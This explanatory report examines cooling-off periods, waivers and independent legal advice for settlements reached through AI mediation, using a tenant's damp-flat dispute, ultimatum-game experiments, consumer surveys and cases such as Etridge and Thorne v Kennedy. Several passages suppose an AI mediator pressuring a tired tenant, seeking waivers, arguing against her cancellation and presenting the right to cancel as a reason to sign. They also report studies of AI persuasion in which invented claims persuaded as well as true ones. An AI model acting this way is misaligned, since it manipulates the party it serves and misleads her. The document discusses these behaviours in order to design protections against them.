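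An exception for urgent cases would let her get the money sooner, but the company may know that she is desperate and have set its offer accordingly, so her need is also a reason to protect her. If she could waive the whole period by ticking a box marked "urgent", the exception would mostly remove the protection from people who need the money too badly to refuse.

Splitting the settlement would often work better, with the urgent part binding at once and the release left until later. On Monday night, for example, the company could pay her $300 and promise to repair the heating by Wednesday. The $300 would count towards any later settlement or judgment, and she would give up no claims until she signed the rest. The interim terms need their own short document stating that she can keep the payment without accepting the remaining terms, because taking the money might otherwise look like agreement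 to everything.

The company takes some risk by paying early. If 10% of tenants refuse the final terms and go to court, and 70% of those lose, the expected cost of a $300 advance that they don't have to return is

$$0.10 \times 0.70 \times 300 = \$21$$

That is a modest trade-off for a settlement that is easier to defend, although a small landlord with one tenant may care more about their own case than about the average.

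Minnesota's mediation scheme for farmers divides the problem in a similar way. Once a farmer has asked for mediation, the lenders involved generally can't enforce their debts against the farm for 90 days, so the farmer can keep working during the talks. Most terms of an agreement have no separate cooling-off period. The legislature reserved the five-business-day cooling-off period for the farmer's consent to early enforcement, which could lead to the loss of the farm.

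The state also helps farmers before the bargaining starts. It must provide a financial analyst within three business days of the request, and an orientation session takes place at least five days before the first meeting. At that session, the analyst checks whether the farmer's records are good enough for mediation. This preparation can reduce the need for delay afterwards. An AI mediator could ask the tenant about damp, other repairs and her deposit when she opens the case, and suggest an inspection before either side has proposed a figure. This also takes time, but there is no offer yet that could expire.

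### Waivers and smaller stakes

If the tenant can waive the cooling-off period by pressing a button, an AI mediator can ask her to do so at 11:01 p.m., immediately after she accepts the terms. The waiver would be no more reliable than the acceptance. This is the best reason for Welsh's insistence that parties should not be able to waive the period. California's exception is safer because it requires a lawyer's signature, but the lawyer may have sat through the same long day and be just as eager to finish. An operator that allows waivers could accept them only from the party's own lawyer, and only after the session has closed.

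A three-day wait would still be absurd for some disputes. If a shop offers to refund a $40 kettle and the customer gives up only her complaint about the kettle, she should get the money right away. This doesn't justify exempting all settlements below a certain amount, because the amount paid is a bad guide to what someone is giving up. The tenant's $900 settlement could release a claim over damp worth several times as much, and $900 may be a month's rent for her.

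An operator could base the length of the cooling-off period on what the parties promise in the draft agreement. The periods below are suggestions that nobody has tested with an AI mediator.

| What the party gives up | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| One small claim that she fully understands, such as the kettle | No wait |
| One larger claim, with a release limited to it | Reflection until the end of the next business day |
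| Claims that nobody has examined | Reflection for at least three business days, longer if she needs an inspection |
| A home, a job or rights concerning children | A longer reflection period, with a lawyer's advice or a court's approval |

An operator that chooses to offer a revocation period has to decide how people withdraw. California's policyholders tell the mediator, which is sensible when the mediator is a person with no reason to argue. With an AI mediator, the tenant would send her withdrawal to the software that proposed the settlement. It might ask for her reasons, remind her of the benefits and offer to improve one of the terms, much as some companies do when a customer tries to cancel a subscription. She should have a cancel button as easy to find as the one she used to sign, and the software should confirm the cancellation without discussion.

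Narrowing the release to the $2,400 claim would also shorten this tenant's wait. Her case would move up a row in the table, and she could sign on Tuesday evening.

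## Do people change their minds when they are given time?

Suppose the tenant agrees in principle to $900 on Monday night but can't sign until Wednesday. By then she may be calmer, she may have learned something about the damp, or the AI mediator's arguments may persuade her less. Experiments and surveys cover all three possibilities, although they involve games, purchases and political opinions instead of legal settlements. Their support for cooling-off periods is mixed, because people who have agreed to something seldom change their minds, although those who have angrily refused a poor offer often become more willing to accept it.

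### An offer of two euros out of ten

Economists study reactions to unfair offers with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum such as €10 with a stranger, the responder. Both receive the proposed amounts if the responder accepts, and nothing if she refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single euro, but people often turn down low offers, apparently because they are angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

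Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, tested whether a short delay would change how people respond to an offer. They recruited 168 students at Maastricht University and paired them to split €10. In half the pairs, the responder saw the offer, answered it immediately and then filled in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes. In the other half, the responder saw the offer and filled in the questionnaire before answering.

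| Offer | Accepted immediately | Accepted after about ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 0% | 66% |
| €2 | 16% | 75% |

For higher offers, the delay made no significant difference. Each version had only 42 responders, and only some of them received a low offer, so these percentages come from few decisions. But the difference for low offers as a whole was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0008). In the published paper, Grimm and Mengel (2011) give the acceptance rate after a delay as 60–80%.

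The responders filled in a questionnaire during the ten minutes and didn't have to think about the offer. One version covered things like their favourite colour, another contained puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, and a third covered their views on social justice. The choice of questionnaire made no significant difference, so a distraction may have been enough.

Proposers knew about the delay and offered slightly less when there was one, though the difference was only borderline significant. Grimm and Mengel calculated that proposers could have gone much lower, because they would earn the most by offering €5 to someone who had to answer immediately and €1 to someone who had to wait. A company that knows the tenant will have two days to calm down might also start with a lower offer.

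### A day to reconsider

Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran an online experiment that was closer to a revocation period, because responders answered before learning that they could change their answer. The 1,250 participants were mostly students. Each proposer could offer either an equal split or 8 for himself and 2 for the responder. Twenty-four hours after answering, each responder got an email with a link back to the decision, and the proposer heard only the final answer.

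Some pairs played for cash, while others played for lottery tickets that were worth €1 each on average but gave a small chance of winning €500, to imitate high stakes cheaply. After the delay, refusals of the unfair offer fell only slightly in the cash game, from 43% to 39%. In the lottery game they fell from 28% to 21%, which was statistically significant on a one-sided test. The published article, *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2015), also reports that the delay reduced refusals in the lottery game.

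The totals hide changes in both directions.

| First answer to the unfair offer | Changed it after a day (cash) | Changed it after a day (lottery) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 9 of 40 | 11 of 31 |
| Accepted | 6 of 54 | 3 of 81 |

Across both games, 28% of the people who had refused changed their minds, compared with 7% of those who had accepted. A revocation period relies on people who accept and then change their minds, as that 7% did.

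That doesn't prove that people can't withdraw from a bad agreement. Accepting always paid more than refusing in this game, and nobody had pressured the responders, so most who accepted had no reason to reconsider. Both experiments also deal mainly with anger, which pushes people towards refusing. At eleven at night, the tenant is more likely to say yes because she is tired, worried or relieved that the dispute might be over. A night's sleep would probably help with tiredness, but neither experiment tested that.

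Delaying an answer had a much larger effect in Maastricht than reconsidering one had online. This is consistent with preferring a reflection period to a revocation period, but the experiments also differed in setting, length and the offers people received. Oechssler and colleagues thought that some responders might have been reluctant to contradict their first answer, which would have hidden part of the delay's effect. If so, an AI mediator weakens a reflection period by asking the tenant on Monday whether she accepts in principle. It could instead show her the draft and tell her to wait until Wednesday to answer.

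High stakes may also change which answer comes to mind first. Oechssler and colleagues gave participants a three-question test in which the obvious answer is always wrong. Among those who got at most one question right, the typical responder took 56 seconds to refuse the unfair offer in the cash game and 114 seconds in the lottery game. The researchers think that when people could win a large prize, their impulse was to accept, and refusing took some thought. An offer of $900 might have the same effect on a tenant who is short of money.

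### When calming down helps the company

Oechssler and colleagues wanted to know whether cooling off prevents negotiations from breaking down, so they counted a refusal that turned into an acceptance as a success. It may not be a success for the person who changed her mind. A tenant who refuses an offer still has her claims, whereas a responder who refuses in the ultimatum game gets nothing.

Suppose the company's first offer is $400 and she angrily turns it down. On the earlier figures, leaving out costs, her claims are worth $720 without damp and $1,220 with it, so she is right to refuse either way. If she calms down by Wednesday and takes the $400, the delay has cost her at least $320 by removing the anger that kept her from accepting a bad deal.

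Whether a delay helps her therefore depends on her first answer and on how good the offer is.

| Her first answer | The offer is too low | The offer is a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, under pressure | Delay gives her a chance to escape | Delay may lose her the settlement |
| No, in anger | Delay may help the company get a cheap settlement | Delay can help both sides |

An operator usually can't tell which column a case belongs in, but it does know whether she said yes or no. The AI mediator could hold a yes for two days before letting her sign, and accept a no without pressing her. Leaving the refused offer open does little harm if she can return to it when she likes. Reminding her of it every morning is different because it relies on her resistance fading. If the company still wants to settle, it can make a better offer.

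People may calm down without a delay. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, sellers were already calmer just after the AI mediator's messages. An operator that treats calmer parties as a sign of quality should also check what they agreed to once they were calm.

### Waiting without learning anything

In the online ultimatum game, the responders had nothing new to learn. The offer was the same the next day, and only one of those who changed their minds had discussed the experiment with anyone in the meantime. Many consumers similarly have little new to learn during a cooling-off period.

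*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) describes a survey of more than 1,400 American consumers that the Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 1981. They had bought something from a door-to-door seller, at a sales party or from a salesperson at work, and should have had three days to cancel. About 82% said the goods arrived after those three days had passed, so most buyers could hardly have discovered that a product was useless while they could still cancel. Only seven people had been dissatisfied before their purchase arrived.

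Shoppers send things back more often when they have them at home. American retailers reported returns of almost 9% of total sales in 2012, well above the cancellation rates that most businesses reported to Sovern. He warns against making too much of this comparison, since the retail figure includes unwanted gifts and fraudulent returns. Still, the difference is consistent with the idea that people withdraw because they find a fault, and that a few days of reflection without new facts often change little.

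The tenant may not discover how bad the damp is until winter, and waiting until Wednesday won't help her find out unless someone inspects the flat. An operator could start her cooling-off period when she receives the surveyor's report, much as Tasmania's period for farmers starts when they receive notice of their rights. The operator would need to set a time limit, perhaps three weeks, so that she couldn't keep the offer open indefinitely by never booking the inspection.

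### How rarely buyers cancel

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses that they believed had to give customers a right to cancel. Most were home improvement contractors. Two hundred agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those said they gave customers written notice of the right. Of these 155, 35% said that no customer ever cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said that a tenth or more of their customers cancelled.

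The businesses described their own customers from memory, and almost nine in ten of the businesses called didn't take part. Sovern suspects that those that did were more conscientious than average, so customers of pushier firms might cancel more often. But older research also found few cancellations. None of the consumers in the 1981 survey said they had used the cooling-off rule. In a second survey for the Federal Trade Commission that year, executives of direct-selling companies reported that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts, although 35% of the executives either didn't know whether their company had any cancellations or left the matter to distributors.

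The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016) reported that an Australian study by Deakin University also found that people offered a cooling-off period almost never cancelled, even when cancelling might have been in their interest. In Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, a researcher recalls earlier work on families who had signed large finance contracts at home for poor-quality educational software and were then very unlikely to cancel within the ten days allowed.

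These were all purchases, and people might withdraw from settlements more or less often. The tenant has no product to test or delivery to look forward to. But she has been in a dispute with the company, so she may be more suspicious of its offer than a homeowner is of a kitchen contractor. Some people regret settlements quickly, as Donna Olam did.

### Satisfied, unaware, busy or attached

The simplest explanation for few cancellations is that most customers are happy. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78% said they were very satisfied with their purchase. Of those who were less satisfied, 87% did nothing about it, and when asked why, 63% said they weren't that dissatisfied. But 27% thought acting would do no good, 27% didn't want to offend the salesperson, and 19% found it too much trouble. This group had only 28 people, so the percentages are rough. The tenant may worry about annoying her landlord,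 though probably not about offending the software.

Some buyers seem not to cancel because they don't know they can. In the same survey, 43% of buyers mentioned the three-day right to cancel without prompting. Another 41% said they knew about it when asked directly, though that figure may overstate how many did. In Sovern's survey, 53% of the businesses that gave only written notice said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also told customers about the right in person. Businesses chose whether to mention it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

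Even among businesses that told their customers they could cancel, 57% reported that fewer than 1% of customers, or none, did so. Better notice helps, but probably not enough to make cancellation common. In a text chat, the closest equivalent to telling someone in person might be a separate message with the deadline and a cancel button, sent when the tenant isn't also reading two pages of terms.

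Some people mean to cancel and never get around to it. Research on shop returns suggests that a longer deadline may not help them. *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers on return policies. It separated five ways a policy can be generous: the time allowed, the money refunded, the effort required, the items covered, and whether the customer gets cash or store credit. RetailWire reported that generous policies overall increased purchases and, by a smaller amount, returns.

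Giving people more time seems to work differently from other kinds of generosity. In destinationCRM, Freling suggested that customers may forget about a product as other commitments take over. Janakiraman told the American Marketing Association (2017) that people with more time are more likely to forget or put off the decision. Extending a revocation period from three days to thirty therefore might not make the tenant any more likely to use it.

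The tenant may also become attached to the settlement. People tend to value something more once it is theirs, which psychologists call the endowment effect. In an experiment that Sovern describes, researchers gave some people a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar. About nine in ten people in each group refused to swap, even though they hadn't chosen their item. In another experiment, just holding a coupon for a restaurant made people prefer that restaurant. By Tuesday the tenant may feel that the $900 is hers, although the company hasn't paid it.

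Before signing, however, she still owns her claims, and the AI mediator's wording could influence whether she feels she would be losing the money or the claims. "Your $900 is waiting" encourages her to sign, while "you will give up your claims over the flat" encourages her to hold back. A fair reminder would mention both the money and the claims.

People also tend to defend decisions they have already made. Sovern cites research in which people rated a racehorse more highly after predicting that it would win. A tenant who has told her sister that she got $900 out of the landlord may not want to look for reasons why it was too little.

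An operator could test which of these explanations matters most. At the end of a revocation period, it could ask a random half of the signatories to choose between two equally large buttons, "Keep the settlement" and "Cancel it", and leave the other half to cancel on their own initiative. If many more people cancelled when they had to choose, satisfaction couldn't explain the low rate in the other group. Asking the people who had to choose, before they did so, whether they knew they could cancel would help to separate ignorance from inertia.

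A more hopeful explanation, which Sovern gave to Marketplace (2024), is that businesses might be offering better deals because their customers can back out, so fewer customers want to. In his 2014 article, he doubted that enough people cancelled to have this effect, but admitted that nobody knows how many cancellations it would take.

### "You can always cancel"

A right to cancel can help a salesperson close the sale. The New Daily reported that Australian telemarketers and door-to-door sellers were using cooling-off periods to push people into unnecessary purchases. In Sovern's survey, 31% of the businesses that answered the question thought the right to cancel made customers more willing to buy, while 58% thought it did not. Other research he cites suggests that people overestimate how likely they are to use such a right, so they buy because they believe they can cancel and then keep what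 they bought.

An AI mediator could do the same without lying. If the tenant hesitates on Monday night, it could say that nothing is final until Thursday and that she might as well sign now. She might then sign, get busy and forget to cancel. The operator could prevent this by instructing the AI never to present the right to cancel as a reason to sign. The AI should still list the right among the terms, answer questions about it, and remind her of it after she signs.

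### How long an AI's arguments last

If an AI mediator persuades the tenant that $900 is a good offer, a cooling-off period might also protect her by giving the persuasion time to wear off. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI can move people's opinions and how much of the change remains months later.

In three of the four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. The human persuaders included champion debaters who had researched the issues in advance, and professional canvassers who had already held thousands of conversations. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

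The AI systems beat every group of humans. The researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, and 2,782 people from these experiments rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation.

| Persuader | Shift right after the conversation | Shift 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |

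AI persuasion therefore fades, but the cooling-off periods in the previous section run from three days to about three weeks. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month over ten months, it would halve about every

$$\frac{10 \times \ln 2}{\ln(12.9 / 1.9)} \approx 3.6 \text{ months}$$

On that assumption, about 98% of it would remain after three days and 88% after 21 days. But opinions may not fade so evenly. If most of the loss comes in the first week, a short wait would do much more good. These experiments can't show whether it does, because nobody asked the participants again within a week.

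Earlier studies followed up with participants sooner, though still after most legal cooling-off periods would have ended. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a one-month follow-up in their own *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) and a two-month follow-up in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). If persuasion can last two months, as the second title implies, the tenant could wait out a three-day period and still believe most of what the AI told her.

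### From an opinion to a signature

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting her consent to a settlement. A participant who moves 13 points towards a policy loses nothing and can drift back later. The tenant has to weigh an amount of money against claims she may not understand, and her signature has legal consequences even if she stops believing in her reasons for signing. She might also think $900 is too little but accept it because she can't face a court case. Someone else might change his mind about the strength of his claim and still refuse to settle.

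The researchers' fourth experiment came closer to a real decision. After a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. By then the charity already had the first donation. An AI mediator's influence likewise has to last only until the tenant signs or her right to cancel runs out.

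The AI systems in these experiments had instructions to persuade and argued for one side, which a neutral mediator shouldn't do. Also, £1 is much less than a tenant's claim. The result mainly suggests what an AI mediator could do if its instructions or training led it to push for a settlement.

Hackenburg and colleagues also reduced the AI's influence during the conversation by making its replies shorter and slower. Their AI systems normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to about 50 words every minute and a half, roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, they made only about 12 claims. The AI's effect dropped by 4.2 points, and its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared.

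Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner had made things up. A tenant who receives ten statements about court fees, delays and her chances of winning may not be able to check any of them that night, and much of their effect could remain on Wednesday.

An operator could limit its mediator to short messages with one or two factual claims each, and keep a list of those claims for the tenant to show to someone else. It could also test the cooling-off period. Some volunteers would receive a realistic offer with the AI's arguments for it, and others would receive the same offer with a plain summary. The operator would ask some people in each group immediately whether they would sign, others after three days and the rest after 21 days. If on day three the volunteers who had received the AI's arguments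 were still more willing to sign than those who had received the summary, a three-day period would be too short to undo the AI's influence.

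## What must independent legal advice include to be a real check?

A tenant who waits before signing will be less tired, but she won't know more about her claim unless somebody tells her. A lawyer can estimate what the claim is worth and explain what she would give up by signing the release and what else she could do. "Independent legal advice" can mean an afternoon with a housing specialist or a five-minute phone call that ends in a signed certificate. How well it protects her depends on what the lawyer sees, how long the lawyer spends on it and who pays.

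### Value, rights and alternatives

Given the earlier figures, whether the tenant should take the $900 depends on her chance of winning and on the damp. A housing lawyer can realistically estimate that chance and would probably ask about the condition of the flat, which nobody did on Monday night.

The lawyer also has to compare the offer with what would happen if the client refused it. *Understanding and Presenting a Mediator's Proposal*, from JAMS, an American company that provides mediators, lists legal and expert fees, the years a case can take, and the risk that appeals or trouble collecting the money will reduce the value of a win among the things to consider. It also includes whether a settlement would save a relationship, which matters to a tenant who wants to stay in her flat. Most of these points favour settling, so a good lawyer will often tell a client to take the offer.

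A lawyer who attends the mediation can also restrain the mediator. An American Bankruptcy Institute article warns that mediators may feel freer to exaggerate when no lawyer is there to notice, and that clients on their own may defer to a mediator's stature. Few tenants will have a lawyer with them during an online mediation late at night, but a lawyer who reads the transcript the next day can still check what the AI mediator told the tenant about court fees, delays and her chances of winning.

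### The core minimum in Etridge

England's most useful account of what this advice should contain comes from cases about marriage and bank loans. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, heard a group of appeals by wives who had put up the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. Before lending, a bank would ask a solicitor to confirm in writing that he had explained the documents to the wife. The wives' lawyers argued that this advice was often so perfunctory that the whole system was "a charade". Lord Nicholls found the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the cases, and he set out what a solicitor should normally do:

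1. Explain why he is involved. If the wife later claims that her husband pressured her or that she misunderstood, the bank will point to the solicitor's advice.
2. Explain the documents and their practical consequences. She could lose her home or go bankrupt.
3. Go through the size of the risk, including how much she could owe, whether the bank could lend more without asking her, and what else the couple could use to repay the debt.
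4. Tell her clearly that she has a choice and that the decision is hers alone.
5. Ask whether she wants to go ahead or would prefer him to negotiate, for example for a limit on what she could owe. He may confirm his advice to the bank only if she agrees.

The solicitor should give this advice face to face, in plain language and without the husband in the room. If the bank won't provide the information the solicitor needs, the solicitor should refuse to confirm anything.

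Lord Nicholls gave the bank duties too. It should write to the wife directly, tell her that the advice is meant to stop her disputing the documents later, and ask her to name a solicitor. It should then send that solicitor the financial details and disclose any suspicion that the husband has misled her. Another judge in the case, Lord Hobhouse, showed why direct contact was necessary. Mondaq's *For Richer for Poorer Until Debt Do Us Part* recounts his concern that some wives did not realise that a solicitor was acting for them or had sent the bank a certificate.

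Estates Gazette reports that an appeal court later called the passage on solicitors' duties a good guide for advising anyone, married or not, who is about to put up substantial security for another person's sole benefit. The tenant is receiving money for herself, so a court might not hold her lawyer to the same list. But the company would rely on her lawyer's involvement just as the banks did, and most of the list fits her case.

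### Applying the list to the damp

| What the lawyer should do | In the tenant's case | What the lawyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the purpose of the review | The company will cite it if she ever challenges the settlement | The operator's rules on review |
| Explain the consequences | She gets $900 and can never claim for the damp, even if it gets worse | The full draft, including the release and the payment date |
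| Assess the risk | The damp could be worth more than the settlement | The lease, photographs, past complaints and any survey |
| Make the choice clear | She can refuse, make a counter-offer or go to court | The deadlines for accepting the offer and for suing |
| Offer to negotiate | The release could cover the $2,400 claim only | Her permission to contact the company |

The company may know more about the damp than the tenant does, for instance if her neighbours have complained or a surveyor has already visited the building. In *Etridge*, the bank had to share what it knew because it usually understood the husband's finances better than the solicitor did. An operator could similarly require the company to hand over earlier reports of damp before it can get a release covering the condition of the flat. If the company refused, the tenant's lawyer should decline to certify the review.

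The transcript would also help, because the tenant might have mentioned a musty smell in the bedroom that nobody followed up. The agreement to mediate should state that each party may show their own conversation to a lawyer, so that nobody has to guess whether confidentiality allows it. The company's chat with the AI mediator would stay private.

Some of what the tenant needs to know is outside a lawyer's expertise. The Law Society's *Undue influence*, guidance for solicitors in England and Wales, requires a solicitor who advises on detailed financial information to have the expertise to interpret it. By the same reasoning, a housing lawyer shouldn't guess how far damp has spread behind a wall. If a surveyor can't come before the offer expires, the lawyer can ask the company to exclude damp claims from the release, so that the tenant doesn't have to value them before signing.

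She may still decide to sign the full release because she is moving out and never wants to hear from the company again, and Lord Nicholls would have let her. He held that a solicitor who thinks a transaction unwise should explain why but cannot veto it, though he should stop acting if the client is being obviously and seriously wronged. He adopted a judge's words from 1911: "I do not think that independent and competent advice means independent and competent approval". An operator should therefore avoid telling the parties that a lawyer has "approved" a settlement when the lawyer has only explained it.

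### How strongly the law can insist

Most rules for mediators only recommend legal advice. Under *Professional Advice*, part of the Hawaii State Judiciary's guidelines for mediators, a mediator who suspects that an outcome may affect the participants' rights should advise them to see a lawyer before they make a formal agreement. Germany's *Mediation Act* (2012), published by Gesetze im Internet, requires mediators to tell parties who have no advisers that they can have outside advisers check the agreement. But the Act defines a mediator as an independent and impartial "person", so this duty may not apply to software.

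An American Bar Association committee considered a divorcing couple without lawyers who wanted their mediator to write up the settlement. According to Hinshaw's *ABA Allows Mediators to Draft Divorce Settlement Agreements With Appropriate Party Consent* (2010), the mediator could do so after advising them to have independent lawyers review it. However, a mediator who adds their own wording, even boilerplate, is probably practising law. An AI mediator that drafts the tenant's settlement would almost certainly add boilerplate, including the release, which is the most important part. The committee's opinion concerned human mediators and isn't law, but an operator that treats drafting as a clerical task should take it into account.

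A recommendation to get legal advice leaves people free to settle without paying a lawyer, but they can scroll past it. In the United Kingdom, an employee generally can't sign away the right to bring a claim under the *Employment Rights Act 1996* unless the settlement meets certain conditions, including independent advice. Brightmine's *What is a settlement agreement?* explains that the advice must cover the terms and their effect, especially on the right to go to an employment tribunal. The adviser must have professional insurance and can be a lawyer or someone whom a trade union or advice centre has certified as competent, but can't work for the employer or act for it in the matter. If the settlement doesn't meet the conditions, the employee can still bring the claim.

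The settlement must also relate to the particular claim. In *Hinton v University of East London*, the Court of Appeal held that a blanket release of all claims was not specific enough. A similar rule for tenancies would force the company to name the damp in the agreement if it wanted to settle that claim, and seeing the word in the draft would probably prompt the tenant to ask about it. The company could respond by listing every defect a flat can have, and the tenant could miss the damp in such a long list, so she would still need someone to read it with her.

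When a couple in France divorces by mutual consent without going to court, the Civil Code requires each spouse to have their own lawyer. Both lawyers must countersign the agreement, and neither spouse can sign until 15 days after receiving the draft. The lawyers largely replace the judge who would otherwise have checked the terms.

| Strength of the rule | If a party never sees a lawyer |
|---|---|
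| Recommendation (Hawaii, Germany, American Bar Association committee) | The settlement can still bind |
| Condition of validity (British employment claims) | The party can still bring the claims |
| A lawyer for each side (French divorce by consent) | The couple can't use the procedure |

Two lawyers would cost more than a $900 dispute is worth, and a person claiming a refund for a kettle doesn't need a lawyer at all. A workable compromise for AI mediation would be to require legal advice only for releasing claims that nobody has examined. The tenant could then settle the $2,400 claim on her own, but she would need advice before giving up the claim about damp.

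### Signing against a lawyer's advice

Australian law also makes legal advice a condition for financial agreements between spouses. In one such agreement that came before the High Court of Australia, each party had to state that they had received independent legal advice on how it affected their rights and on its advantages and disadvantages. The woman in that case had received excellent advice, but it didn't protect her.

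Ms Thorne and Mr Kennedy, as the court called them, met online in 2006. She was 36 and living in the Middle East with no substantial assets. He was a 67-year-old property developer worth at least $18 million. She moved to Australia to marry him, and they set the wedding for 30 September 2007. About eleven days beforehand, he told her they were going to see solicitors about an agreement and that there would be no wedding unless she signed.

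The next day he took her to an independent specialist in family law, whom the court called Ms Harrison, and waited outside in the car. Thorne first learned the terms at that meeting. She would get nothing if the couple separated within three years, and $50,000 if they separated later and had no children. By then her family had arrived from Eastern Europe and her dress was ready.

Harrison put her advice in writing, explained it in person and told Thorne not to sign the agreement. Thorne understood her to mean that it was the worst agreement Harrison had ever seen. Thorne signed it four days before the wedding. In November, Kennedy telephoned during Thorne's meeting with Harrison to ask how much longer she would be. Thorne then signed a nearly identical replacement, again against Harrison's advice. Thorne and Kennedy separated in 2011.

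Harrison had done most of what Lord Nicholls asked of a solicitor, but in *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) the High Court of Australia still held that Thorne was not bound by either agreement. Five of the seven judges, writing together, found that Kennedy had exerted undue influence and acted unconscionably. They relied on the trial judge's finding that Thorne felt powerless because without the relationship she would have had "no job, no visa, no home, no place, no community". Harrison's advice about how bad the agreement was could not give her any of those things.

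The judges also thought that her signing despite strong advice against it could itself be evidence of undue influence. The banks in *Etridge* hoped to use legal advice for the opposite purpose, and a solicitor's confirmation normally did protect the lender. But the pressure on the English wives came from their husbands, while Kennedy was himself a party to the agreement. A property company that pressures its tenant directly is in Kennedy's position, so a lawyer's certificate might not save its settlement.

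More time didn't help Thorne either. Nearly six weeks passed between her two signatures, and the wedding was no longer a deadline, but she depended on Kennedy as much as before. A tenant could be in a similar but milder position if she is behind on her rent and believes the company will evict her for refusing $900. A lawyer could tell her whether an eviction would be lawful and might find her emergency help with the rent. But if the threat is real and she has nowhere else to go, she may sign no matter what the lawyer tells her.

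Most settlements that people sign against advice will still stand, because adults are free to make bad bargains and few depend on the other side as completely as Thorne did. An operator could look for the exceptions by asking each party privately, before any terms appear, what would happen to them if they refused to settle. If they say they would lose their home, job or visa, a human should take over the case.

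### Paying for the review

Legal advice is expensive compared with many disputes. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* notes that most people who go to court without a lawyer do so because of the cost. Suppose a lawyer offers to review settlements for a fixed fee of $150. If the lawyer discovers something like the damp and gets the company to leave it out of the release, the tenant keeps a claim worth $500. On money alone, the review is worth buying if the chance of that exceeds

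$$\frac{150}{500} = 30\%$$

A tenant with no reason to suspect a hidden claim would put the chance of one much lower and sensibly decline, even though she is the kind of person who would miss it.

The company could pay the lawyer's $150 fee instead, and it has a reason to, because a settlement that a lawyer has reviewed is usually harder to challenge. But a company that expects to pay the fee may offer $750 instead of $900, which would leave the tenant paying for the advice. Advice centres could do some of this work for less, and British employment law already accepts their certified advisers.

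The tenant should choose the lawyer, whoever pays. In *Etridge*, some wives had no say in who advised them, and often the same solicitor acted for their husbands. Lord Nicholls told the banks to ask the wife to name a solicitor, but he allowed her to use her husband's. He accepted that a wife might hold back in front of her husband's solicitor, and that the solicitor might put her interests second without realising it. He still thought the extra expense of a separate solicitor was not justified, partly because some wives would prefer someone the family knew. A solicitor who agreed to advise her would owe professional duties to her alone on that matter, and would have to stop advising her if other interests interfered.

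That compromise makes sense for a couple who share a household and pay their legal bills from the same money. The tenant and the company share neither a household nor money, so her lawyer should have no connection with the company.

A lawyer the platform supplies has a less obvious conflict. Someone who reviews forty settlements a month for the same operator depends on it for work, and may hesitate to recommend refusal too often. It would help to pay the lawyer the same fee whether or not the tenant signs, and to let the tenant choose any qualified lawyer instead of one on the operator's list. The operator could also publish how often its reviewers suggest a change, since 500 reviews in a row without one would probably mean the reviewers weren't reading closely.

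A careless review can leave the tenant worse off than no review. Under *Etridge*, the bank could normally assume that the wife's solicitor had done the job properly, and if he hadn't, her remedy was to sue him. If the tenant signs without a lawyer, she can at least tell a judge that she had no independent advice. Once a lawyer has signed a certificate after a five-minute call, she may lose that argument and gain only a claim against the lawyer. The British requirement for insurance is valuable because it means there should be money to pay her if the advice was negligent.

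Operators can make such certificates harder to sign without reading the file. The lawyer could confirm having seen the full draft, spoken to the tenant alone, asked about claims outside the original dispute and explained the alternatives to settling, rather than only that "independent advice was given". The advice should go only to the tenant, because the company has no right to learn that her lawyer thinks she has a weak case.

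### Using a second AI as the reviewer

A chatbot could review a tenant's settlement at any hour for almost nothing. It could explain in plain language that the release covers every claim over the flat, and ask whether anything is wrong with the flat. Many people already use AI for legal help. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two recent studies that detected AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers.

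Where the law requires advice for an agreement to be binding, a chatbot's review won't meet that requirement. Khan, a trainee solicitor at the British firm Thackray Williams, warns that an employment settlement is binding only if an independent human lawyer signs it off, so an AI-only law firm can't complete one. She is right that the adviser must be a person, but she slightly overstates the rule, since a certified union official or advice worker can also sign off. Her firm also has a commercial interest in the requirement because it sells legal advice from humans.

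In a tenancy dispute with no such rule, the tenant can ask any software she likes, and the question is how much the answer is worth. A second AI adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the AI mediator. The chance that both overlook a claim is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{mediator misses}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses} \mid \text{mediator missed})$$

Suppose the mediating system and the reviewing system each miss hidden claims in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both miss the same claim in 4% of cases. If the reviewer fails in half the cases where the mediator failed, the figure is 10%. If both systems run on the same underlying model and read the same summary of the dispute, the figure could approach 20%, and the second review would add very little.

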